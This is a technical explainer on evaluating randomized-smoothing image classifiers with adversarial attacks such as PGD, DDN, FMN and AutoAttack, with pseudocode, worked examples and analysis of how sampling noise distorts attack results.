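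This objection mostly doesn't apply to a smoothed classifier, which itself averages over many draws for each prediction. Some randomness remains when the defender takes few draws. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues abstained on 12% of unattacked test images with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

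## Fixed-budget attacks with projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the most popular attack for testing ordinary networks. Despite its name, it changes the input to increase the loss. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attribute PGD's popularity to the fact that it needs little computation and gives good results in many cases. Salman and colleagues adapted it to smoothed classifiers by replacing the network's exact gradient with an estimate from m noisy copies of the input.

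### One run, step by step

```
input: image x, label y, budget ε, steps T, samples m, noise level σ

δ ← 0
repeat T times:
    draw η_1, …, η_m from N(0, σ²I)
    p ← average of F(x + δ + η_i)_y over the m draws
    v ← gradient of −log p with respect to δ
    δ ← δ + (2ε/T) · v/‖v‖             (step)
    if ‖δ‖ > ε:  δ ← ε · δ/‖δ‖          (project)
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x           (valid pixels)

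run the prediction procedure on x + δ with n fresh draws
success if it returns a label other than y, or abstains
```

Every step has the same length, 2ε/T, because the attack divides the gradient by its norm. With T = 20, each step covers a tenth of the budget. If the first ten steps point in the same direction, the attack reaches the edge of the ball and has ten steps left to move along it.

Clipping can't push δ out of the ball. The original image is valid, so clipping only moves pixels back towards their original values. The attacker adds the noise after clipping, so many noisy copies have values below 0 or above 1. An attacker who clipped the noisy copies too would be attacking a different classifier from the one the defender runs.

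To reuse the same noise throughout, the attacker moves the draw above the loop.

The attack never checks for success during the loop. A bad batch of noise can send a step in the wrong direction, but it can't change the step's length, extend the budget or end the run early. In DDN, noise can also change the step's length, because that length depends on the result of a success test.

The final prediction has its own sampling error. Salman and colleagues count an abstention as a loss for the defender, and they found that empirical accuracy rises with n, the number of draws, because the defender abstains less often. The same perturbations therefore look more damaging when the defender takes fewer draws.

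The pseudocode returns the last iterate. An attacker can easily keep the iterate with the highest loss instead when the target is an ordinary network, but on a smoothed classifier each loss is an estimate. The average of 128 probabilities can have a standard error of up to 0.044, so the highest of 20 estimates may be highest only because of the noise sampled for it. An attacker who wants the best iterate should compare a few candidates on a larger noise sample, then submit only the best one to the prediction procedure.

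### A run on the flat boundary

The earlier example had a plane at distance 0.5 from x, with σ = 0.5. We now attack it with ε = 0.6 and T = 20. F jumped from 1 to 0 at the plane, which would make every backpropagated gradient zero, so we assume here that F falls steeply but smoothly, with the same vote shares and with every noisy copy's gradient perpendicular to the plane. Each step then moves x by 0.06 straight towards the plane.

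| Steps taken | Norm of δ | Vote share of the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 9 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The label flips at the ninth step, but the attack doesn't check for this and continues to the edge of the ball. The last ten steps achieve nothing, since each one pushes δ outwards and the projection brings it back. A defender will return the wrong label with 100,000 draws but will usually abstain with 100.

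Suppose that each gradient estimate contains an error as long as the true gradient and at right angles to it. Each step then moves only 0.042 towards the plane and the same distance sideways. If the attacker draws fresh noise for each step, the sideways errors mostly cancel, because an image has thousands of coordinates and the errors point in nearly unrelated directions. The attack takes 14 steps instead of ten to reach the edge of the ball, but it ends 0.585 closer to the plane with a vote share of 0.43, which is almost as good as the exact run.

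If the attacker reuses the noise and the error stays the same at every step, the errors don't cancel. The attack moves in a straight line at 45 degrees to the right direction, gets only 0.42 closer to the plane and fails, leaving the correct class at 56%. Real attacks with reused noise should do better, because the error changes as the input moves, but this case is still a reason to prefer fresh noise for evaluation when m is small.

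### One run per budget

To draw a robustness curve, the evaluator runs the attack on every test input at several budgets and plots the share of inputs that withstand the attack at each budget. Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) did this on CIFAR-10 in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, using the 20-step attack at budgets of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2.

The runs at different budgets take different paths because the step length depends on ε. The attack may therefore succeed on an input at ε = 0.5 but fail at ε = 1.0, even though a perturbation of norm 0.5 is also within the larger budget. Counting each success at all larger budgets removes this inconsistency and avoids attacking the same input again.

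An attack with 20 steps of 128 samples needs 2,560 forward and backward passes per image at each budget. Running it at four budgets on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 takes about 100 million of each, if no work is reused between budgets. Prediction can take even more computation. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, the attack at one budget takes as long as about 7,700 forward passes, while a prediction with 100,000 draws needs 100,000. Evaluators who are short of computation should probably reduce the number of prediction draws first, at least for inputs where the vote isn't close. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) used 200 attack iterations but only 1,000 draws for each prediction.

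### What the attack found

Salman and colleagues ran the 20-step attack on the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. They published the resulting empirical accuracies only as curves, but we can bound them using certified accuracies. The certified accuracy of the attacked classifiers is a lower bound. The certified accuracy of Salman and colleagues' own adversarially trained classifiers is an upper bound, since they report that it was higher than the empirical accuracy of the attacked classifiers, measured with 128 samples.

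| Radius | Certified accuracy, Cohen and colleagues | Certified accuracy, Salman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 29% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% |

At a budget of 0.5, the attack left Cohen and colleagues' classifiers with an accuracy between 43% and 58%. Their true robust accuracy is in the same range, but we can't tell from this range how much of the remaining gap comes from a weak attack and how much from a conservative certificate. Each curve shows the best of several classifiers at each radius, so no single classifier achieves the whole curve.

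Gao and colleagues used the attack to separate the effect of smoothing from the effect of training on noisy images. Training on noisy images gave some robustness even without smoothing, but smoothing was ineffective without that training.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) compared PGD on a smoothed classifier with PGD on a version that reuses one fixed set of noise draws for every prediction. With about five or more noisy copies per prediction, the two had the same robust accuracy. The paper concludes that the robustness comes from averaging over nearby points, not from the unpredictability of the noise. This favours the attacker, who can estimate the average even though the draws are unpredictable.

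*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) attacked a smoothed safety filter that labels combinations of text and images as safe or unsafe. The attack directly optimised the smoothed probability of "safe", with 20 iterations and 1,000 noise samples, and never violated the certificate. This is weak evidence about the filter's actual robustness, because the test covered only 20 examples and no attack, however strong, should break a valid certificate within its radius.

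### Restarts and other losses

PGD can get stuck, so evaluators often run it several times from random starting points and count the input as broken if any run succeeds. On a classifier with random predictions, this can produce successes by chance. Suppose the defender abstains on an input one time in ten. Ten restarts that don't change the vote will still produce at least one abstention 65% of the time.

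*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) points out that even a clean image will probably be rejected if one evaluates it often enough. To avoid this, the paper fixed the noise vectors for each attack. Robust accuracy then remained stable under restarts, and increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 lowered it only marginally. For a smoothed classifier, the attacker can instead use separate noise to choose among the restarts and submit one candidate for prediction.

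The attacker can also use a margin loss computed from the smoothed probabilities, or run a targeted attack. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10 takes 23,040 forward and backward passes per image and budget.

Croce and Hein tested attacks using their own version of the margin loss on ordinary networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Attacking nine target classes in turn beat five untargeted restarts in 35 of 36 cases, and one model's robust accuracy fell from 49% to 38%. The gain is probably smaller on a smoothed classifier when most of the wrong votes go to a single runner-up, because the untargeted attack already pushes towards that class.

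### The ℓ∞ version in torchattacks

torchattacks, a public library of attacks for the PyTorch framework, includes a version of Salman and colleagues' attack under the name PGDRS. It averages the softmax probabilities before taking the logarithm, draws fresh noise at every step and returns the last iterate. But it limits the largest change to any pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm) instead of the Euclidean length. Each step therefore uses only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient, and a coordinate whose estimated slope is almost pure noise moves as far as one with a clear slope.

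The default ℓ∞ budget is 8/255. If all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image change by that much, the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, so it can succeed without contradicting a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Salman and colleagues convert an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius by dividing it by the square root of the number of coordinates, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 2.3/255.

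The defaults are also weak for an evaluation. The code takes 10 steps with 5 noise samples each, which is 50 gradient computations instead of 2,560. The documentation lists 40 steps as the default, so anyone reporting results should set the number of steps explicitly.

### Automatic step sizes and AutoAttack

Croce and Hein blame many of PGD's failures on its fixed step size. Their alternative, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with steps of length 2ε, long enough to cross the whole ball, and adds momentum from the previous step. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57 and 70, and more often after that. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step length and continues from the best point so far. It does the same if the last check left the step length unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since.

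On 43 ordinary networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, APGD with cross-entropy beat the best of six fixed-step variants on 32.

APGD is the core of the AutoAttack package. Croce and Hein's documentation for *AutoAttack* (2020) describes a mode for randomised defences that runs APGD once with cross-entropy and once with a rescaled margin loss, averaging 20 gradients at each step. In the original paper, this approach, combined with a gradient-free attack on some models, lowered the reported robust accuracy in all nine evaluations of randomised defences, and by more than ten percentage points in seven. One defence's robust accuracy fell from 52.8% to 26.3%. Croce and Hein left out their minimum-norm attack because it returns points so close to the decision boundary that a small change in the noise can restore the correct label.

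None of those defences was a certified smoothed classifier, and using this mode on one causes three problems.

1. The mode averages the wrong quantity. As *Less is more* describes it, AutoAttack averages the loss over random transformations, so it follows A instead of J. The evaluator can fix this by giving the package log G, estimated from m noisy copies, as if it were the network's raw scores. The softmax of log G is G, so the cross-entropy becomes J. With m = 128, 100 iterations then take 12,800 gradient computations per loss, provided the evaluator turns off the extra 20-fold averaging.
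2. APGD compares noisy losses. If noise dominates the comparisons, only about half the steps appear to raise the loss, so APGD halves the step length at almost every review, whatever progress it is making. Shrinking steps are often useful in noisy optimisation, so this may do little harm, but the step size no longer adapts to the problem.
3. The package can accept a lucky success. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found that the mode overestimated robustness because it accepted an adversarial example after a single wrong answer. When the evaluators tested each candidate 20 times and kept the one with the lowest accuracy, the results were similar to those of plain PGD with 20 steps and 10 gradients per step.

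*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) also found that PGD with averaged gradients generally beat AutoAttack, and the margin grew with the number of noising steps in the defence. Both papers studied purification defences. The third problem should be milder for a smoothed classifier if each evaluation uses many noisy copies.

### Where the method breaks

A step length of 2ε/T makes the total path 2ε long, whatever T is. If the attack goes straight to the edge of the ball, the remaining path of length ε can turn δ by at most about one radian, or 57 degrees. Raising T from 20 to 200 doesn't increase this limit, so if the gradient near x points far away from the best direction, the attacker needs longer steps or a different starting point. More steps do help when the gradient changes quickly along the path, because the attack follows each gradient for a distance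 of 2ε/T before computing a new one.

A fixed step size that ignores ε can be too small to reach the edge of a large ball. The earlier attack of Cohen and colleagues used 20 steps of 0.1, so it could not have reached the edge of any ball with a radius above 2.

The step size can affect the result as much as the choice of attack. For one purification defence, *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* reports robust accuracies of 47% with steps of 0.005 and 63% with steps of 0.025. Croce and Hein warn against judging an attack by its number of iterations, because with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off after a few iterations. An evaluator should therefore vary the step size and the number of steps separately, and repeat this at the largest budget.

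Whether a run succeeds, even a well-tuned one, shows little about the size of r*. At ε = 0.6, an input counts as broken whether r* is 0.05 or 0.59, and as robust whether it is 0.61 or 3. When the attack succeeds, the final vote can give a tighter upper bound on r*. If the wrong class wins at x + δ with a certified radius of R′, the attacker can move back towards x by almost R′ without changing the label, so r* is at most ‖δ‖ − R′. In the flat example with ε = 1.0, the wrong class gets 84% of the vote, R′ is 0.5, and the bound equals the distance to the plane. On a curved boundary, the certificate is usually conservative, which makes the bound too large.

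## Minimum-norm attacks with decoupled direction and norm

The main minimum-norm attack on smoothed classifiers is decoupled direction and norm (DDN), which Salman and colleagues adapted alongside PGD. Sampling noise harms DDN more than PGD, because DDN tests for success at every step and takes most of its steps close to the boundary, where the vote is nearly tied.

### Why the closest example is harder to find

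An attacker cannot enforce misclassification with a simple projection, because projecting x onto the set of misclassified inputs means finding the nearest point in that set. That point is the closest adversarial example, which is what the attacker is looking for.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the constraint with a penalty. In the untargeted version, the attacker solves

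minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · lead(x + δ) over δ.

The lead is the raw score of the correct class minus the highest raw score among the other classes, or zero if that difference is negative. To keep the pixels valid, the attacker writes each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimises w.

The weight c is hard to choose. Suppose the boundary is a plane at distance r*, and the lead shrinks by a for each unit that x moves towards the plane. After x has moved a distance s, the objective is s² + c · a · (r* − s), which is smallest at s = ca/2. The solution reaches the plane only if c is at least 2r*/a, but the attacker knows neither r* nor how quickly the lead will shrink along the way.

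A larger c does no harm in this example, but on real networks Carlini and Wagner found that it often makes the first steps reduce the lead as fast as possible, regardless of distance. They recommend the smallest c that succeeds, which gave a solution within 5% of the best 70% of the time and within 30% of it 98% of the time. Finding that c requires a search. When they compared objectives, they tried 20 values of c per attack, with 10,000 optimisation steps for each.

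Rony and colleagues plotted the best weights that a nine-value search found on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The weights ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained networks often needed higher weights, which is consistent with the formula 2r*/a if their boundaries are farther away or their scores change more slowly.

### DDN line by line

DDN has no penalty term, so there is no penalty weight to choose. The gradient sets only the direction of δ, and a success test sets its length.

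```
input: image x, label y, steps K

δ ← 0;  ε ← 1;  γ ← 0.05;  best ← none
for k = 1 to K:
    v ← gradient of −log F(x + δ)_y with respect to δ
    success ← (f(x + δ) ≠ y)
    if success and δ is shorter than best:  best ← δ
    u ← δ + α_k · v/‖v‖                     (step)
    if success:  ε ← (1 − γ) · ε            (shorten)
    otherwise:   ε ← (1 + γ) · ε            (lengthen)
    δ ← ε · u/‖u‖                           (project onto the sphere)
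    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x               (valid pixels)
return best
```

One pass through the network gives both the gradient and the result of the success test. The attack then takes a step of length α_k along the normalised gradient. Normalising matters because the cross-entropy gradient of a well-trained network is tiny at the original image and grows by orders of magnitude on the way to the boundary. Carlini and Wagner found cross-entropy the worst of the seven objectives they tried, since no single value of c works for both the smallest and the largest gradients. DDN can use cross-entropy because only the gradient's direction affects the step.

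DDN projects δ onto a sphere, rescaling it to norm exactly ε after each step, whereas PGD projects onto a ball and leaves shorter perturbations unchanged. DDN makes the next perturbation 5% shorter after a success and 5% longer after a failure. Clipping after the rescaling can shorten δ slightly, so the attack compares successes by their actual norm rather than by ε.

Once the direction has settled, the length oscillates across the boundary. One success and one failure together multiply the length by (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ², which is 0.9975. The oscillation therefore drifts inwards by 0.25% every two steps, which lets the attack locate the boundary more precisely than to the nearest 5%.

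We can follow this on the plane at distance 0.5, with an exact gradient and an exact test.

| Step | Norm of δ after the step | Label from g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.050 | wrong |
| 2 | 0.998 | wrong |
| 15 | 0.512 | wrong |
| 16 | 0.486 | correct |
| 17 | 0.511 | wrong |
| 33 | 0.501 | wrong |

After 33 steps, DDN has found an adversarial example only 0.1% longer than necessary.

### The settings

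Rony and colleagues used a starting norm of 1, γ = 0.05, and a step length α that falls from 1 to 0.01 along a cosine curve. Early steps can therefore change the direction much more than late ones. At a norm of 1, a step of length 1 at right angles to δ turns it by 45 degrees, while the last step turns a perturbation of norm 0.5 by at most about one degree.

They derived γ from the number of steps. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image moves one colour value by 1/255. Because they round the pixels after every step, the length has to fall below 1.5/255 for the attack to find such a change. Starting from 1, a hundred successive reductions achieve this only if

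γ > 1 − (1.5/255)^(1/100) ≈ 0.05.

A shorter run needs a larger γ to cover the same range of norms. Salman and colleagues kept γ = 0.05 when they used DDN for training, although they took only 2 to 10 steps. With that γ, ten steps from a correctly classified image can produce only norms between 0.66 and 1.63 before any clipping or cap, wherever the decision boundary is. Microsoft's *predict.py*, a script for evaluating smoothed classifiers, instead recomputes γ from the number of steps and a cap on the norm. With a cap of 0.25, it sets γ to 0.037 for 100 steps and 0.31 for ten.

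Later code, in SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.advlib_attacks.advlib_ddn*, has a default starting norm of 8/255, about 0.03, and also decays γ along a cosine curve. A small starting norm suits ordinary networks, which fail at small distances. But a smoothed classifier can have r* of 0.5 or more, and if γ starts at 0.05 and decays to zero, a hundred failures in a row lengthen δ only to about 0.37. This version therefore needs a larger starting norm for smoothed classifiers.

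### Results on ordinary networks

DDN's main appeal in 2018 was its speed. Rony and colleagues compared it with the full Carlini and Wagner search on 1,000 images from each of three datasets. The norms are means over successful attacks.

| Dataset | DDN, 100 gradients | Carlini and Wagner | Gradients used by Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.456 | 1.396 | 54,007 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.150 | 0.154 | 36,009 |
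| ImageNet | 0.383 | 0.469 | 21,309 |

On CIFAR-10, DDN took 4.7 seconds to attack all 1,000 images, while the full Carlini and Wagner search took half an hour. When the Carlini and Wagner attack was limited to 100 gradients, its lowest mean norm on CIFAR-10 was 0.173, even with settings tuned for each dataset. DDN used the same settings for every dataset.

After 1,000 steps on MNIST, DDN, at 1.424, was still slightly behind the full search. On ImageNet, an older attack called DeepFool had a lower median norm than DDN (0.266 against 0.323), but it failed on 1.5% of the images. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary.

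### Sampling the gradient and the success test

To attack a smoothed classifier, the attacker replaces the gradient of −log F with the plug-in estimate from m noisy copies. The attacker must also replace the success test, but Salman and colleagues don't specify how. The most direct choice is to count the labels that f gives to the same m copies and call the step a success if some wrong label gets more votes than y. This takes no extra passes through the network. The attacker could also compare the averaged probabilities, but those can disagree with the vote.

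A run of 100 steps with 128 samples per step takes 12,800 forward and backward passes, the same number as running the 20-step PGD attack once at each of five budgets. The Carlini and Wagner search would take about 4.6 million passes, based on the gradient count given above.

With 128 samples and an even split, the counted vote share has a standard error of √(0.25/128) = 0.044. To see what this means for the attack, we can convert it into a distance. I know of no published measurement of this error for DDN, so the figures from here on are my own calculations for the flat boundary, where the vote share changes by 0.4/σ per unit of distance at the tie. Dividing gives

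0.044 / (0.4/σ) ≈ 0.11σ.

With σ = 0.5, this standard error is 0.055. Near a norm of 0.5, a 5% change in length is 0.025, so the standard error is more than twice the adjustment that the test is supposed to control. The error is at least as large for other boundaries, because the slope bound behind the certified radius implies that no vote share can change faster than in the flat case, and where the share changes more slowly, the same sampling error corresponds to a larger distance.

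The next table shows how often the test reports success at different norms when the plane is at distance 0.5. True successes start just beyond 0.5.

| Norm of δ | True share of the correct class | Reported success, m = 128 | Reported success, m = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.400 | 0.58 | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.450 | 0.54 | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 0.475 | 0.52 | 29% | 3% |
| 0.500 | 0.50 | 46% | 49% |
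| 0.525 | 0.48 | 64% | 96% |
| 0.550 | 0.46 | 79% | over 99.9% |

The 128 samples that Salman and colleagues found sufficient for PGD may therefore be too few for DDN.

An isolated wrong answer changes the length of δ by only 5% in the wrong direction, and later tests usually reverse the change. A binary search is more fragile, because one wrong answer can discard the half of the interval that contains the boundary. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) measured this effect on an attack that sees only labels and uses binary search to find the boundary. Randomly changing 5% of the labels on MNIST raised the attack's median perturbation from 0.006 to 0.022. The Carlini and Wagner attack also uses a binary search, over c, so noisy success tests would probably hurt it in a similar way.

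### Keeping the smallest apparent success

The last line of DDN is more vulnerable to a noisy test than the length update is. It returns the smallest perturbation that passed the test, which is likely to have passed by luck. At a norm of 0.45, a single test gives a false success 16% of the time, and ten tests would give at least one 83% of the time.

A run doesn't stay at 0.45 for long, but it passes through often enough to record a false success there. If we treat the perturbation's norm as a random walk that shrinks with the probabilities in the m = 128 column and grows otherwise, a 100-step run typically returns a norm of about 0.46. The correct class still has 53% of the vote at that norm, so the returned perturbation is not an adversarial example. A 1,000-step run typically returns about 0.44, because the extra steps give the attack more chances to record a false success. On an ordinary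 network, extra steps can only improve the answer.

When the success test is noisy, combining attacks makes false successes more likely, because each additional attack adds chances of one, as restarts do for PGD. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) runs a pool of minimum-norm attacks and keeps the smallest distance that any of them finds for each input. This is sound for the deterministic networks it studies, where every success is genuine. Pooling can also find noticeably closer examples. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, Rony and colleagues found a mean norm of 1.84 with DDN alone and 1.69 with the best of three attacks on each image.

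An evaluator who reports the returned norms without checking them will make the classifier look less robust than it is. Checking only the returned perturbation on a large sample can cause the opposite error, because the perturbation will fail and the evaluator may count the input as robust. But the run also found perturbations that did change the prediction, at norms such as 0.52 and 0.55, and DDN discarded them in favour of the false success.

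### Retests, larger samples and margins

The simplest correction is to save every apparent success instead of only the smallest. After the run, the attacker retests them on fresh noise in order of increasing norm and returns the first that passes. With 10,000 draws, the standard error falls to about 0.0125σ, or 0.006 in the example. A retest needs only forward passes. The retests should still use a strict significance level, because testing many candidates raises the chance that one succeeds by luck.

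The attacker can also take more samples during the run, but only where they are needed. At a norm of 1.05, the wrong class gets 86% of the vote and a few dozen copies settle the matter. Close to the boundary, the number of samples that brings the standard error down to one length change is

m ≈ (π/2) · (σ/(γr*))².

For σ = r* = 0.5 and γ = 0.05, this is about 630 copies. An input with r* = 0.25 needs four times as many, so the success test needs the most copies for the inputs that are easiest to attack. The attacker can compute the gradient on 128 copies and run only the forward pass on the rest.

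Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether it helps to distribute samples unevenly. When they repeated every query three times and took the majority answer, the median perturbation at a 5% error rate fell from 0.022 back to 0.007, but at a 10% error rate it was still 0.013. Their method replaces the binary search with a statistical one. It keeps a probability distribution over the boundary's location, queries where the answer would be most informative, and estimates how noisy the answers are. This kept the median at 0.006 at both error rates. Fixed repetition should help even less with a smoothed classifier, because the error rate rises towards one half near the decision boundary, where DDN makes most of its queries.

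A third option is to record a success only when the wrong class has a clear majority. The attacker can borrow the certification test that *RRISE* (2026) describes and require the lower confidence bound on the wrong class's share of the votes to exceed one half. At the 5% level, this takes 74 votes out of 128, and δ needs a norm of about 0.6 to get that many half the time. With 2,048 copies, it takes 1,062 votes, and the corresponding norm is 0.52. Requiring a margin with few samples therefore produces genuine adversarial examples, but their perturbations are longer than necessary.

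It is better to apply the margin only when deciding which perturbations to save. The length update can keep using the plain majority, which holds the search near the true boundary. At an exact tie, the 5% rule still passes about one test in twenty, so a long run also needs a final retest. Carlini and Wagner included a similar margin, κ, in their penalty, which makes the optimiser continue until the wrong class leads by a chosen amount, although they set κ to zero in their own attacks.

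All these corrections still reduce each batch of votes to a yes or a no. A 100-step run collects about 11,000 votes near the boundary. If the direction has settled, fitting one curve to all of them would locate the plane in the example to within about 0.006, using the same computation that gave an answer of 0.46.

### Reusing the noise

If the attacker draws m noise samples once and reuses them, the success test always gives the same result for the same perturbation. This removes the random jitter, and DDN behaves as it does on an ordinary network, with the usual 5% oscillation in length.

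However, it now finds the boundary of a different classifier, the majority vote over those particular m copies. In the flat example, that boundary is a parallel plane. Each copy crosses the original plane at its own point, and the majority changes when the median copy crosses. The median of m normal draws has a standard error of about 1.25σ/√m, which for m = 128 is again 0.11σ. The sampling error is as large as before, but it stays fixed for the whole run. DDN would return a norm of 0.5 give or take 0.055, and about half of the returned perturbations would fail on fresh noise.

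On a curved boundary, I expect more than half to fail, because the attack can also overfit its direction to the sampled noise. With fresh noise at every step, each δ is tested on draws that were not used to choose it, so the only bias comes from keeping the smallest successful δ.

Microsoft's script draws the noise once per image, runs DDN or PGD with it, and then applies the prediction procedure with 100,000 new draws. This final check catches false successes but doesn't repair them. The script also records only whether the final prediction was correct, not the norm, so a DDN run gives the result for one cap instead of an estimate of r*. By default, the script uses a single noise vector, which typically shifts the sampled boundary by a distance of about σ. In the flat example, the one noisy copy would start on the far side of the plane about one time in six, before the attack had changed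 anything.

When a returned perturbation fails the retest, the attacker can lengthen it by a few per cent at a time, in the same direction, until it passes on fresh noise. In the flat example, a displacement of one standard error requires lengthening the perturbation by about 12%. The procedure needs no further gradients and gives a valid upper bound on r*, up to the error rate of the retest.

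## Estimating the distance to the boundary

DDN lengthens a failed perturbation by 5% whether the correct class has 51% of the vote or 99%. Several other attacks use the size of that lead to compute how far to move. Let M be the margin, meaning the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. If M kept falling at its current rate, x would reach the boundary after a distance of

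M(x) / ‖∇M(x)‖.

This linear estimate is exact when M is a linear function. Otherwise, its accuracy depends on how well the slope at x matches the slope along the path to the boundary.

### The Fast Minimum-norm attack

Pintor and colleagues use the linear estimate in their Fast Minimum-norm attack (FMN). Like DDN, FMN updates a length limit ε separately from δ. There are three cases:

- If no perturbation has succeeded yet, ε becomes ‖δ‖ + M(x + δ)/‖∇M(x + δ)‖.
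- If the current δ fails but an earlier one succeeded, FMN multiplies ε by 1 + γ.
- If the current δ succeeds, ε becomes either (1 − γ)ε or the norm of the best example so far, whichever is smaller.

FMN then takes a normalised gradient step to reduce M, shortens δ to length ε if it is longer, and clips the pixels. It uses the linear estimate only to reach the boundary for the first time. After that it changes ε by a percentage, as DDN does, except that γ decays almost to zero. FMN needs no starting length, and it can start from an input of another class, after a ten-step binary search between that input and x.

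On ordinary networks, this made little difference under the ℓ2 norm. Pintor and colleagues attacked three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with 1,000 queries per image, using one setting for all images. The median perturbation norms were 0.67, 0.74 and 0.91 for FMN and 0.66, 0.77 and 0.91 for DDN. FMN took 28, 23 and 7 queries to get within 10% of its final norm, while DDN took 13, 20 and 4. FMN's clearest advantage was under the ℓ1 norm, which DDN doesn't support.

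DDN found closer examples than FMN on one robust MNIST network, with a median distance of 1.15 against 1.56. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images may have hindered FMN's first steps. They did not test smoothed classifiers, but propose averaging gradients over randomly perturbed inputs as future work.

### Which margin to use

For an ordinary network, M is a difference between raw scores. A smoothed classifier outputs only averaged probabilities or vote shares, so the attacker must choose a scale for them, and the linear estimate depends heavily on this choice.

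The flat boundary with σ = 0.5 shows how much. If the correct class has a share p of the vote, its margin could be the difference in shares, p − (1 − p), the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), or the difference on the Φ⁻¹ scale, which is 2Φ⁻¹(p). All three are zero at a tie. With exact values and gradients, they give these distances:

| True distance | From the difference in shares | From the log odds | From Φ⁻¹ |
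|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 4.4 | 0.77 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 56 | 1.00 | 1.5 |

Far from the boundary, p is close to 1 and hardly changes as x moves. The difference in shares stays near 1 while its gradient shrinks towards zero, so the estimated distance grows without bound. If the boundary is flat, the difference is linear in x on the Φ⁻¹ scale, and FMN's first limit is then exactly right.

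This is easy to implement. According to Ecosyste.ms' *adv-lib*, an index page for Rony's library of attacks, the library includes DDN, FMN and FAB, and its attacks take a model that returns raw scores. An attacker can therefore wrap the smoothed classifier in a function that keeps G slightly away from 0 and 1 and returns Φ⁻¹(G) for each class.

FMN also needs an accurate gradient length because it divides by it, whereas PGD and DDN discard the length. Random errors tend to make an estimated gradient too long. If the error is as long as the true gradient and at right angles to it, the estimate is √2 times as long as the true gradient, and the computed distance in the flat example falls from 0.5 to 0.35. The attacker can correct for this by splitting the noise draws into two independent halves, estimating the gradient of G from each, and taking the dot product of the two estimates. Because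 the errors are independent, the dot product equals the squared length of the true gradient on average.

False successes also harm FMN more than DDN. Suppose a noisy test accepts a perturbation of norm 0.46 when the boundary is at 0.5. DDN records the false success but keeps searching near 0.5. In FMN, every later success pulls ε back to 0.46 or less, and as γ decays, ε eventually can't grow back. An attacker should therefore retest each new best example on a larger sample before using its norm to cap ε.

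### The certificate as a worst-case linear estimate

The certified radius R has almost the same formula as the linear estimate. On the Φ⁻¹ scale, the margin is Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), and it can fall by at most 2/σ per unit of distance. R is the margin divided by this maximum slope, whereas the linear estimate uses the slope measured at x.

The measured slope can't exceed the maximum, so with exact quantities the linear estimate is never smaller than R. In the flat example, the slope equals the maximum everywhere, so the certificate, the linear estimate and the true distance are all 0.5. If an attacker computes a linear estimate below R, the cause is sampling error, and R is the better value to use.

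R is guaranteed not to exceed the distance to the boundary, but the linear estimate can be too long or too short. Two examples on the number line with σ = 1 show both errors.

- Let f return class 1 between −1 and 1 and class 2 elsewhere. At x = 0.1, class 1 has 68% of the vote and R is 0.47. This point is near the middle of the interval, where the slope is small, so the linear estimate is 3.5. The prediction actually changes after a move of 0.83.
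- Let f return class 2 between −0.61 and 0.61 and class 1 elsewhere, as in the example of Cohen and colleagues. At x = 1, R is 0.54 and the linear estimate is 0.71. But class 1 wins the vote everywhere, so there is no boundary to find.

The certificate can't use the measured slope because the slope may increase on the way to the boundary. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the certificate depends only on the class probability. Cullen, Montague and colleagues ask whether information from points near the input could give a larger ℓ2 radius. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead assumes more about the network. It derives a new radius using the base classifier's Lipschitz continuity, which is a limit on how fast its outputs can change. Because this limit applies everywhere, it can support a guarantee.

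### Projecting onto an estimated boundary

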